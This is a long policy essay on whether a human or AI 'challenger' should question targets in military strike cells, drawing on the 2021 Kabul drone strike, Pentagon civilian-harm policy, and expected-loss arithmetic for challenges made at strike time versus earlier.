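A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, starts from failure. The leader announces that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster. In this case it is tomorrow morning, and the strike has killed a crane crew. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down how it happened. They then read out one reason each, going round the table until the reasons run out, while someone records them, and the leader changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. The writing comes before the talking so that a junior analyst has committed to a reason before the colonel gives an opinion. It also helps that nobody has to oppose the plan, only to explain a failure that the leader has already declared. (Whether this improves decisions is a question for the experiments on dissent.)

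In an argument for the rival hypothesis, one person or a small team has to make the best case for a different answer. They state it as definitely as the original, for example "This is a crane lorry unloading at a warehouse." For each piece of evidence, they ask how likely it would be if the lorry were a crane and how likely if it were a launcher. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the odds, however alarming it looks. A long boom seen from above may well be an example. Then they name an observation that would separate the two answers, such as a reload vehicle close by or men shifting pallets for an hour, and ask whether anyone has looked for it. Finally, they present the case to whoever decides, who should hear it from them and not in the original team's summary.

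A practised group can complete any one of these in about an hour. The schools taught them mainly for campaign plans and intelligence estimates, where an hour's delay matters little. If a launcher may drive off in ten minutes, there would be time for only part of one, probably the question of what observation would distinguish a launcher from a crane.

### How far the record reaches

Most of this work concerned plans and estimates, and the people doing it had days or weeks. The Abbottabad review was relatively quick, but a handful of analysts still had days to examine one house. The illustrative Maven cell had under three minutes per candidate. The three cases don't show that a challenge remains useful when it is done that quickly.

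None of the cases had a comparison group either. To judge whether the office improved Aman's assessments, we would want to compare Aman with a similar directorate that had no such office, or at least count how often the office's objections were right or wrong and record what changed as a result. The schools trained officers for years, but I know of no study showing that headquarters with a trained red team made measurably better decisions than headquarters without one.

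The well-known cases are also unrepresentative. People remember the devil's advocate of September 2023 because Hamas attacked, and Van Riper because he sank a simulated fleet and then criticized the exercise. Histories rarely mention a red team that delayed a sound plan for a week or caught a wrong grid reference. The known cases are therefore poor evidence of how often challenge helps, and they probably make brilliant challengers and stubborn commanders look more common than they are.

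These cases are better evidence of how a challenge can fail. Aman's office could write to anyone in the leadership, but it changed nothing important in the two weeks it had. Van Riper proved his point in the simulation, and the people running it then changed the result. Either problem could arise in a strike cell on its first day.

A proposed target may in one respect be easier to challenge than the estimates these red teams worked on. The historians of Aman's office complain that analysts often wrote judgements so vaguely, or mixed so many claims together, that a critic could hardly find the argument to attack. "This vehicle is a rocket launcher" is a single definite claim, and someone can often establish after the strike whether it was true. A force that recorded its challengers' objections could therefore eventually count how many were right.

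## The case for a challenger inside the strike cell

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity, and nine members of his family. The general who investigated the strike suggested putting someone in the strike cell to question what everyone else thought they were seeing. Supporters of that idea have a strong example in Kabul, because the cell watched the car for eight hours and had many chances to notice its mistake.

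### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at an airport gate had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Commanders expected another attack. General Frank McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, gave a timed account of the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the cell and the leaders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. A white Corolla appeared repeatedly in the intelligence. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State.

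At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out and took a bag from a third. According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, the cell noticed that it was a computer bag because the airport attack had involved one. Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop, as the *New York Times* reporter Azmat Khan explained on Yellowstone Public Radio (2022). A challenger could have pointed out that many people carry a computer bag to work, and that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan.

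The car picked up another man and reached a second compound at 9:35. The cell didn't know that this compound included the office of Nutrition and Education International, the charity that employed Ahmadi. By McKenzie's times, the Corolla was parked there until 11:22 and again from 2:00 to 3:47 p.m., more than three and a half of the eight hours, and the innocent explanation was that the men were at work.

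Shortly before the car left at 11:22, the men took bags and jugs out of the boot. At about the same time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. The match must have seemed striking, but a challenger could have asked how many other people in a city of millions were unloading a car at that moment.

In the afternoon, several men loaded the boot with containers of water that analysts took for explosives. Ahmadi's home had an erratic water supply, so he filled large bottles to take back to his family, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

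From 4:11 p.m. the car dropped off its passengers one by one, the first at the place where a man had got in that morning. This looks a lot like someone giving his colleagues a lift home, but McKenzie did not explain how the cell interpreted it.

At 4:51 the Corolla backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The cell feared the car could reach the airport within moments. A man walked up to the car, and the cell took him for an accomplice. He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military, and the courtyard was part of the family home. The missile hit at 4:53. The cell chose that moment because the car was stationary, and its members believed no civilians were nearby.

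Investigators later found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, so roughly when the car arrived. Four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch, according to Just Security. Khan says Ahmadi's children, nieces and nephews were running out to meet him. The strike killed seven children, aged 2 to 16 according to a list published by CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians.

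The cell had eight hours to work out what the car was, but only about two minutes to see who was in the courtyard.

### What the inspector general found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who had no connection to operations in Afghanistan, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His full report is classified, but a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified, so outsiders still can't tell whether anyone in the cell raised a doubt.

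General Said thought the original intelligence was sound and that the mistake came when people linked it to a particular house and car. After that, they could interpret everything Ahmadi did as confirmation. The general told reporters that the Corolla the intelligence described was never under surveillance.

Communication problems made the mistake harder to correct. The strike cell was in Qatar, and the teams operating the drones could send it extra context only through a secure chat. CNN and the *New York Times* reported that CIA analysts had signs that children were present, but that the warning did not reach the cell in time. The person who approved the strike was in a third location. Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, identifies that person as General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at Kabul airport. Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’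 Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, attributes the decision to a strike cell commander, but places that commander in Kabul.

The summary lists three recommendations from General Said: procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information across the cell and its supporting teams, and a review of how cells check for civilians. He was more specific at his press conference. Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that he imagined "somebody sitting in the strike cell" who would tell the others that the activity they found suspicious could also be benign. Stars and Stripes reports that he wanted people to ask questions such as "what else could it be?"

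He limited the recommendations to hurried self-defence strikes in cities and made no strong claim about what they would have achieved in Kabul. An official familiar with the report told reporters that better communication might have raised more doubts but may not have prevented the strike.

Critics thought this was too little. Just Security found it hard to understand why the military had not introduced something as basic as red teaming long before. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, said in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* that investigators had made the same recommendations many times after earlier mistakes.

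### How the proposal became policy

In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and he approved it that August. Objective 5 of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) addresses target misidentification and the cognitive biases that can cause it. It requires the combatant commands (the top US operational headquarters, such as Central Command) to develop red teaming policies for targeting. The plan describes red teaming as "an independent function" that is sometimes a deliberate step in the targeting cycle but is "continuous in nature".

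The plan also defines a red team, for the joint manual on intelligence, as a group of trained staff who can independently explore alternatives, including from the point of view of the enemy and of civilians. The team can act as devil's advocate, but it normally supports plans, operations and intelligence. Units below the level of a combatant command or a joint task force may form one as needed. The plan told the Army to set up a red team school, about a year after the Army had closed the one at Fort Leavenworth.

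Eight commands were to get two full-time posts each, starting in the 2023 fiscal year. In the long term, the Pentagon expected to need four at each combatant command and four at each subordinate command responsible for joint fires (strikes that combine weapons from several services), subject to a staffing study. Keeping one seat in one strike cell filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. Two people would have to work 84 hours each, and even four could only just manage it, working 42 hours each with no leave.

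General Said suggested a challenger for self-defence strikes under time pressure, but the plan's Objective 5 puts red teaming in the joint targeting process, which self-defence strikes can bypass. A command could follow the plan fully and still have no challenger present for another strike like the one in Kabul. Objective 5 also leaves open who the red team reports to, what data it can see, and whether it can stop a strike. The stated aim is to give commanders flexibility. Objective 5 does not mention AI.

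The Department of Defense's next document, the instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), was weaker on this point but more durable. The Pentagon uses instructions to set lasting policy and assign responsibilities, as the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) explains. This one requires commands to have guidance and processes for protecting civilians in both deliberate and dynamic targeting. These should cover, among other things, "Efforts, such as red teaming, to reduce the likelihood of target misidentification". Because red teaming is only an example here, a command could probably comply by running a training course on cognitive bias, without having a red team.

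All of this describes the policy on paper, before the change of administration in 2025 put its future in doubt.

### Does the argument hold?

Supporters of a challenger in the cell start from the claim that many wrong strikes begin with a misidentified target. The action plan states only that misidentification "can be a frequent cause of civilian harm". According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the *New York Times* obtained over 1,300 Pentagon reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and found that flawed intelligence and rushed targeting had led to many of the deaths. These reports can't show how often strikes go wrong, because they cover only strikes that allegedly harmed civilians. I also haven't seen a reliable figure for the share of wrong strikes that began with a misidentification.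 But the claim is plausible, and misidentification is particularly dangerous because the collateral damage estimate won't catch it.

Supporters also assume that a cell can't see its own bias. The Kabul strike fits this assumption. General Said reported that whenever he asked people why they had made a decision, they gave him a logical answer. If each step seems reasonable to the person taking it, people have little reason to question the whole chain. The pattern continued after the strike, when the cell took a large fireball as proof that the car had carried explosives, although the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

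However, the Kabul error happened partly because the cell didn't know that the second compound housed an aid organisation. They could have learned this from a better database, without anyone having to argue. Similarly, in Kunduz in 2015, an American aircrew without a usable no-strike list attacked a hospital and killed more than forty people. A challenger who asks who uses a building is helpful only if somebody can find out.

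It is much less certain that an outsider would have done better. Outsiders did establish the truth about Kabul, but the journalists had security camera footage and witnesses, and General Said had weeks to go through the data. A challenger in the cell would have had the same drone video, the same 60 warnings and the same memory of the 13 dead as everyone else. After a few months in the job, the challenger might not be much of an outsider. One wrong strike can't settle this, and experiments that compare groups with and without an assigned dissenter are better evidence.

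A challenger also needs time to ask questions. McKenzie insisted that Kabul "was not a rushed strike", but he also said that his forces had no time to study the target's normal pattern of life. Both can be true, because eight hours is too short to establish a pattern of life but long enough to ask many questions. Few AI-generated proposals would get anything close to eight hours, and a cell that handles thousands of candidates a day could not give each one a human challenger.

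### What the job would involve

Neither the plan nor the instruction describes the job in enough detail for a commander to fill it. The following version seems workable.

The challenger would not depend on the strike cell's commander for appraisals or promotion. He or she could belong to the combatant command's red team and report to its head, but have a direct line to whoever approves the strike. In Kabul, that would have meant a line from Qatar to the airport. Without it, the cell could have summarised the objection before the approver heard it, or left it out.

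The challenger would also have access to the full video, with the ability to rewind it, the original intelligence reports instead of the cell's summary of them, and the chat from the supporting teams. People in the cell were busy with several threats and vehicles at once, so someone whose job included reading that chat might have caught a warning that the others missed.

If an AI system proposed the target, the challenger would record a judgement before seeing the system's label or confidence score. Suppose the software identifies the vehicle beside the warehouse as a rocket launcher with 93 percent confidence. The challenger, seeing only the images, writes "probably a crane lorry, possibly a launcher, 70 to 30". This disagreement gives the cell something specific to investigate. Agreement would also be more informative than usual because the challenger judged the images independently, although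 a good decoy could fool both.

In the Kabul strike, the idea that the car was "the ISIS Corolla" had much the same effect as an AI label would have had, though no public account mentions one. A challenger sitting in the cell would hear such an idea within minutes, so the challenger should probably make the first judgement in another room and join the cell afterwards.

The questions would be few and the same each time:

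1. What links the intelligence to this particular building, vehicle or person?
2. What else could it be, and would it look any different if it were?
3. Where has it stopped, and who uses those places?
4. What should be visible if the identification is wrong, and has anyone looked for it?
5. Who has come into view in the last few minutes, and is anyone watching only for civilians?

Working from a fixed list of questions is quicker than inventing objections under stress. It also makes the challenge less personal, since everyone knows the challenger will ask the same questions whatever they think of the target.

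The hardest choice is whether the challenger should only advise or also have hold authority, the power to stop a strike until someone answers a named question. An adviser is easier for commanders to accept but also easier to ignore. A challenger with hold authority might delay a strike that would have saved lives. This is a serious problem in self-defence, where commanders are responsible for protecting their own troops. One compromise is a hold that covers a single question, expires after a few minutes, and can be overridden if the commander records a reason. For an imminent attack, I would start with advice only, plus a rule that the approver has to hear the objection directly. The case for hold authority is much stronger where a delay would do little harm.

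### Would it have worked in Kabul?

The first question, about what linked the intelligence to the house, addresses the central mistake, but if a challenger had asked it at 9 a.m., the cell would probably have given a confident answer and carried on. Nearly three weeks later, McKenzie still said that the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that militants had fired rockets from it the day after the strike. Later reporting by the *New York Times* suggested that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was.

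Asking where the car had stopped looks much more promising. The Corolla first reached the charity's office more than seven hours before the missile hit, and it later went back. That left time to check the address with other agencies or with people who knew Kabul. Learning that it was a charity's office would have given the cell an ordinary explanation for the visits, the bags and the passengers, though it would not have cleared Ahmadi completely, since an attacker could work for a charity. The check could also have found nothing. Just Security suggests that the military either lacked a full record of such places or had not put it into a system for protecting them.

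Questions about the containers could have led the cell to either conclusion, because jugs of water and jugs of explosive can look alike from a drone. The useful follow-up would have been to ask whether anyone had seen the men filling them, but the public record doesn't establish whether the video available to the cell showed that.

Asking the last question might have saved the children even if the cell was still wrong about the car. General Said stressed that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for one, which is a good argument for having somebody look only for civilians. The challenger would have had about two minutes to notice the child, speak up and persuade an approver in another country to wait. Waiting also seemed risky, because everyone believed the car held a bomb and could reach the airport quickly.

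A successful challenge could also have improved security by freeing the drones that were following Ahmadi to look for the vehicle that the intelligence actually described. McKenzie said that limited resources had kept his forces from tracking anyone else as closely as Ahmadi's car.

### The problem of hindsight

Good questions about the Kabul strike are easy to write now that everyone knows the jugs held water. On the day, "could that be water?" would have been one of many possible doubts about one of several vehicles. General Said made the same point about the people in the cell, who had the same data he did but only hours to digest it.

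A fixed list deals with part of this objection. "Where has it stopped, and who uses those places?" would be a sensible question about almost any suspicious vehicle, including a real car bomb, so someone could put it on the list without knowing how a strike turned out. But I wrote the list above after reading about Kabul, so its fit with that strike is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

The bigger difficulty is that Kabul can't show how often a challenger would object to a sound strike. Two days earlier, US forces had struck a man in Nangarhar province whom McKenzie described as a key attack planner. Somebody could have asked what else he might be, too. Suppose that a cell proposes 100 strikes, of which 10 are on the wrong target. A challenger who objects to 7 of those 10, and to one in five of the rest, would give the cell a chance to avoid seven terrible mistakes but would also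 question 18 correct strikes. That may be an excellent trade if each objection costs ten minutes and the target is a parked vehicle. It is a much worse one if the targets are about to attack. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

The armed forces could test challengers by replaying recordings of past strikes, some on the right target and some on the wrong one, and stopping each recording before the launch. Challengers who did not know the outcome would work through their questions in the time that the original cell had. Researchers could then count how many wrong strikes the challengers caught and how many sound ones they would have delayed, and compare the results with those of ordinary analysts who saw the same recordings. The 2023 instruction already tells commanders to archive strike data as far as practicable, so some of the material should exist. Objective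 5 does not call for a test like this.

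## The case for challenging earlier, or adding no challenger

A challenger who questions sound strikes will sometimes let a real enemy get away. Opponents of putting a challenger in the strike cell object to that risk, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want no new reviewer, because strikes already go through lawyers, damage estimates and commanders. Others want more challenge, but days or months earlier, while planners are still building target lists and testers can still reject the software.

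### The case against another reviewer

After the staff's checks, a proposal still needs approval from an officer who is meant to be a sceptic. Matt Schoenfeldt, a retired artillery officer who ran operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, writes in National Review's *The Stunning Lack of Accountability for the Botched U.S. Drone Strike* that the senior officer who authorises a strike is there to be "a dispassionate observer". He would hold that officer accountable for a bad strike. A critic of challengers could add that an extra adviser makes it harder to tell whose mistake it was.

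Some cells already question a target in the last minutes. War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, a first-hand account by the targeting officer of a Marine task force in Iraq, describes a strike on a large adobe house beside the Euphrates where, according to extensive reporting, Islamic State kept weapons. Higher headquarters approved the strike on condition that somebody watch the house first, because civilians used the road in front. Just before the aircraft began their final approach, four men walked up from the river and went inside. The strike liaison phoned at once to ask whether they had weapons and whether the target was still valid. The officer couldn't tell if they were armed, but thought they fitted the earlier pattern of activity, and the bombs fell a few minutes later. The task force had questioned the target without creating a new post to do so, though the officer is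 still not certain that the men were fighters.

Delay can also kill a force's own troops. Charles Pede, a retired lieutenant general and former top lawyer of the US Army, argues this in Articles of War's *Mind the Gap* (2024). He imagines an enemy attacking an American position from the edge of a town. The defenders may not know whether civilians are still in the buildings, but hesitation "may mean capture, death, and defeat". He thinks the procedures in the 2023 civilian harm instruction may be unworkable in such a fight and must give way to the law of war.

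Pede's evidence that hesitation is already a problem comes from a training exercise. In 2020 he spoke to six senior infantry commanders who had come under simulated mortar and artillery fire from a fortified city. They believed they had the authority to fire back, but instead of doing so they checked with headquarters first. He blames three decades of peacekeeping and counterinsurgency, and he fears that new specialists with their own reporting chain could make the habit worse, because subordinates will feel watched and take fewer risks. If he is right, adding a challenger would also deter people from proposing some strikes at all. That is plausible, but an anecdote from an exercise can't show how often real troops have died waiting for permission, and nobody appears to have published a count. The six commanders were also checking their authority to fire, whereas a challenger would ask whether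 they had the right target.

Pede supports the policy if commanders apply it carefully, and his best story arguably favours a challenger. In Mogadishu in 1993, militants ambushed an American convoy, and the brigade commander ordered helicopters to fire. Pede, then a lawyer on the staff, had said only "But, Sir" when the commander changed the order to warning shots. The crowd of fighters and civilians scattered, and no one on either side was hurt. The objection took a second or two. Pede says that lawyers needed decades to earn the trust of battle staffs, and that a newly arrived challenger wouldn't have it. His objection to adding a challenger is therefore partly about who speaks, as well as how long it takes.

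Other critics object to any policy that requires more than the law does. *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*, a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, criticises the 2023 instruction for having commanders consider alternatives to a risky attack "even when the attack would be lawful". It argues that commanders have always weighed civilian harm, and that the policy takes that judgement away from them. It also argues that the policy rewards enemies who hide behind civilians, because every extra restriction makes a human shield more useful.

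The commentary gives no figures for its claim that human shields are the main reason civilians die in US operations. Even if the claim is right, it concerns civilians near real military targets, not misidentified targets. Bombing a crane lorry by mistake has no military value to weigh against the harm, so this objection is much stronger against the wider policy than against a red team.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sided with the critics. Just Security quotes him promising an audience of generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He applied similar reasoning to software in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. (The Defense Department has used that second name since September 2025.) He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that doesn't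 behave quite as its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", gave a monthly board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, and wanted new models in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy concerns how quickly forces get AI systems, and doesn't mention challengers or how long a strike cell may take. But in it Hegseth accepts more errors in return for speed, as opponents of a challenger do.

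Most of the commanders said to be burdened by the civilian harm policy wanted to keep it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes a poll from early 2025 in which Hegseth offered the top commands a choice of a 65 percent staff cut, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine chose the staff cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make its operations less efficient, but the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Hegseth cut it from just under 200 people to around two dozen.

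The poll is decent evidence that commanders did not find the programme a serious obstacle. It is weaker evidence for a challenger, because few organisations volunteer to give up staff and because these staff had other duties. They sometimes acted as a "red team" that pushed back on strikes, but they also studied civilian life in combat zones and trained others. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff.

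### Moving the challenge upstream

The moderate version of this view accepts that targets are sometimes wrong and that the people who chose them may not notice, but holds that the last ten minutes before a strike are a bad time to look for mistakes. Nobody can trace the owner of a warehouse or commission a new satellite image while a launcher has its engine running. Also, if a red team finds early on that a building on the map is now a clinic, the corrected entry can protect it from every later strike, whereas an objection in the strike cell covers only one.

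A red team would naturally start with the target list. For each standing or on-call target, it could ask how old the newest evidence is, who uses the building now, and what would have to change for the target to stop being valid. It could then examine the data behind the list. For example, three reports of a launcher beside a warehouse are much weaker evidence if two of them repeat the first.

Targeting decisions can also be challenged earlier, when the rules for an operation are written. Commanders could decide in advance that a crew may strike a vehicle it has just seen firing rockets, but not a parked one based only on an overhead image. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only under narrow conditions that people set beforehand. It urges allied governments to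 agree now which targeting judgements must stay human. Setting rules early can also loosen controls. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later strategy, covering warships and Marine units, in which an "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

The 2022 action plan required the Joint Staff to standardise forces' terms for levels of certainty. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Joint Staff had put common terms into doctrine, which is only advisory, but had still not set the level of confidence an approver needs for positive identification (DoD OIG, 2026). Two commands could therefore correctly apply different standards to the same blurry image of a lorry.

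The last upstream task is testing the AI system. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in an Army corps's evaluations, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. They know of no newer public figure. They want independent testers to repeat that comparison on classified operational data for every new model version, and to measure how carefully operators check the output at wartime speed.

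Advocates of earlier testing cite the American Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust them. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions failed, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. A sceptic in the crew would have had the same problem. The deaths would have been easier to prevent earlier, by testing those assumptions or giving the crew a second source to consult.

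### When a strike-time challenge pays

The disagreement about timing can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let q be the chance that a proposed target is wrong, and h the chance that the challenger catches the error. Let f be the chance that the challenger wrongly stops a valid target, and d the chance that a valid target gets away during the delay. W is the loss from a wrong strike and M the loss from missing a valid target, in the same units. A challenge pays if

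q·h·W > (1−q)·[f + (1−f)·d]·M

The left side is the expected harm the challenger prevents. The right side is the expected loss from valid targets that the challenger stops or that escape during the delay. The term (1−f) avoids double counting, since a target the challenger has stopped can't also be lost to delay.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable values, that q is 0.05, h is 0.4 and f is 0.05, and a force considers 1,000 proposals. Fifty are wrong, and the challenger catches 20 of them. It also wrongly stops about 48 of the 950 valid ones. If d is 0.02, about 18 more valid targets escape. The force has then avoided 20 wrong strikes and lost about 66 valid ones, so the challenge is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a missed valid one. If d is 0.5, about 451 valid targets escape, the total loss is about 499, and a wrong strike has to be about 25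 times as bad.

The result depends heavily on how many targets are wrong to begin with. The table gives the break-even ratio of W to M with h and f held constant.

| Chance that the target is wrong (q) | Few targets escape (d = 0.02) | Half escape (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 130 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 25 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 12 |

The table provides a good argument for vetting targets earlier. If earlier vetting cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, a strike-time challenge becomes about five times harder to justify. The errors that survive good vetting are probably the hardest to spot, so h would fall too. A challenger who caught only one error in ten, at the original 5 percent error rate, would need ratios of about 13 and 100. But by the same arithmetic, a challenger is easier to justify where a system proposes targets quickly and nobody has vetted them much.

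Nobody has published a value of q for approved American strikes. Maven's 60 percent accuracy can't be used as one because it concerns objects in images, and people discard many false detections before anyone proposes a strike. Israeli officers put the error rate of Lavender, a system that flagged suspected militants in Gaza, at about 10 percent, according to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting. A force could estimate its own rate from records of past strikes, but this is getting harder in the United States. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database.

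The formula also slightly understates the benefit of a challenger, because wrong targets leave during the delay too. If the "launcher" is a crane lorry and its driver goes home before the strike, nobody bombs him, even though the challenger missed the mistake. If wrong targets leave as often as valid ones, the second ratio falls from about 25 to 14, while the first hardly changes. However, the formula also omits any general hesitation of the kind Pede fears, which would count against adding a challenger.

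### Fixed and fleeting targets

The chance of losing a fixed target, such as a warehouse, during a half-hour challenge is close to zero. If the challenger wrongly stops the strike, staff can answer the question and propose the strike again, so M is roughly the loss from a day's delay. W may also be large, because a building can hold many people. A force could reasonably require a challenge before every strike on a fixed target and give the challenger authority to hold the strike, unless the building poses an immediate threat.

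The adobe house in Iraq was a fixed target, although it did not feel like one in the last few minutes. The officer recalls that the situation "didn't allow for time to consider", but gives no reason why striking the house could not wait. The aircraft would eventually have run short of fuel, and the fighters might have moved some weapons across the river. These drawbacks of waiting are real, but probably small compared with the chance that the four men had been fishing.

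For a launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, however, a challenge makes sense mainly if it adds no delay. If the nearest aircraft is eight minutes away, the challenger can spend those eight minutes looking for evidence of a crane while the crew gets ready, and d stays near zero. Once the aircraft arrives, the commander should usually decide based on whatever the challenger has found. The same value of d does not suit all dynamic targets, because some are only new to the staff and are not about to move.

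When troops are under fire, a missed target may lead to several soldiers' deaths, so W may be no larger than M, and the challenge fails even when d is 0.02. The identity of an enemy who is shooting is also less often in doubt. Pede's argument is strongest here, and preventing mistakes has to depend mostly on rules and training before the battle.

### Problems with relying on earlier checks

Several checks give much less protection if they all use the same information. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in five. If their misses are independent, one error in 125 gets past all three. If they read the same faulty report and overlook the same things, one in five does. Many people check a strike, as critics point out, but most of them, including the lawyers and damage estimators, take the identification as given.

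Upstream vetting also goes out of date. If one listed building in a hundred changes its use every month, about 21 in 100 entries will be wrong after two years, however careful the original work was. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 apparently involved outdated intelligence. A force can set expiry dates for target files, but vetting a building again can't identify four men who walk into it just before the strike. Someone with permission to object therefore has to check again at that point.

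Urgency is harder to deal with because a cell's estimate of the time available often rests on the same belief that a challenger would question. The strike cell in Kabul feared delay because it mistakenly believed the car held a bomb. A cell that is too confident in its target underestimates q, so it sees too little benefit in a challenge and too much danger in waiting. Schoenfeldt fairly points out that waiting to strike a real car bomb can put more civilians in its path. But he also writes that he never saw a suicide car with more than one person inside, and asking why the Kabul car had carried passengers would have taken no time.

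The moderate view also depends on upstream work that the Pentagon has been cutting or has not set up. The Army re-established its red team school and ran a first course in 2023, but DoD OIG found that it later halted funding for the instructors. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. Congress has since authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for military AI, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for all three.

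KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes similar gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that handles education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A commander who turns down a challenger on the grounds that other people have already tested the software and questioned the target would need to check that they have.

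## The case for a second AI system as the challenger

Advocates of using a second AI system as the challenger want it to look for reasons why a target may be wrong before a person approves it. Software might be able to check who uses the building and how old the picture is for each of several thousand proposals a day, which no human team could do.

Advocates of an AI challenger argue mainly from volume. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to help prioritise them, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The War on the Rocks article urging allies to agree which judgements must stay human divides a day by the 1,000 strikes of the war's opening, which gives about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes one approver handling the strikes one at a time. Ten approvers working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per decision. But a force considers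 many more targets than it strikes, and any human challenger would need time on top of the approver's.

The article proposes using AI "as a live red team" that keeps testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. No such system has been built or tested, and some of the criteria are poorly suited to a machine. The author admits that no algorithm can settle whether to kill an enemy commander who is also in secret ceasefire talks. Software is much better suited to questions such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, because somebody can often check the answer later.

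### Mistakes that a machine might catch

The school strike in Minab is the advocates' favourite example. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies mostly on unnamed sources, who blame the people who compiled the target list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of old and new images if something seems odd. But a reviewer with outdated information has little reason to notice anything odd, so the comparison is least likely to happen where it would help most. An AI challenger could run it for every target, even if no reviewer had raised a doubt.

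Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would probably not have made the mistake, but he describes no test of this. A program that flags every new wall in a country at war would also flag many real military sites.

Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, of the American research organisation CNA, start from a broader record. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents and propose four alerts:

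- People or vehicles have moved into the target area. Lewis and Ilachinski call this a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings.
- The scene has changed since staff made the collateral damage estimate, for example because more cars are now parked outside. They knew of no standard tool that checked for this.
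- The vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that the drone began following.
- The building carries a protected symbol, such as a red cross, which an infrared camera can make hard to see.

By 2022 only the symbol detector had gone through field experiments, which Australian forces ran. Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgement to match AI methods to causes of harm, so their work shows where to look for useful tools, but not how well the tools would work. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* still gives designers a list of common failures to work from, instead of one famous strike, because it sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm.

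The alert for new arrivals fits the Kabul case well, because the video showed a child before the launch. But a detector might also have missed the child, as the human viewers did.

### Three designs

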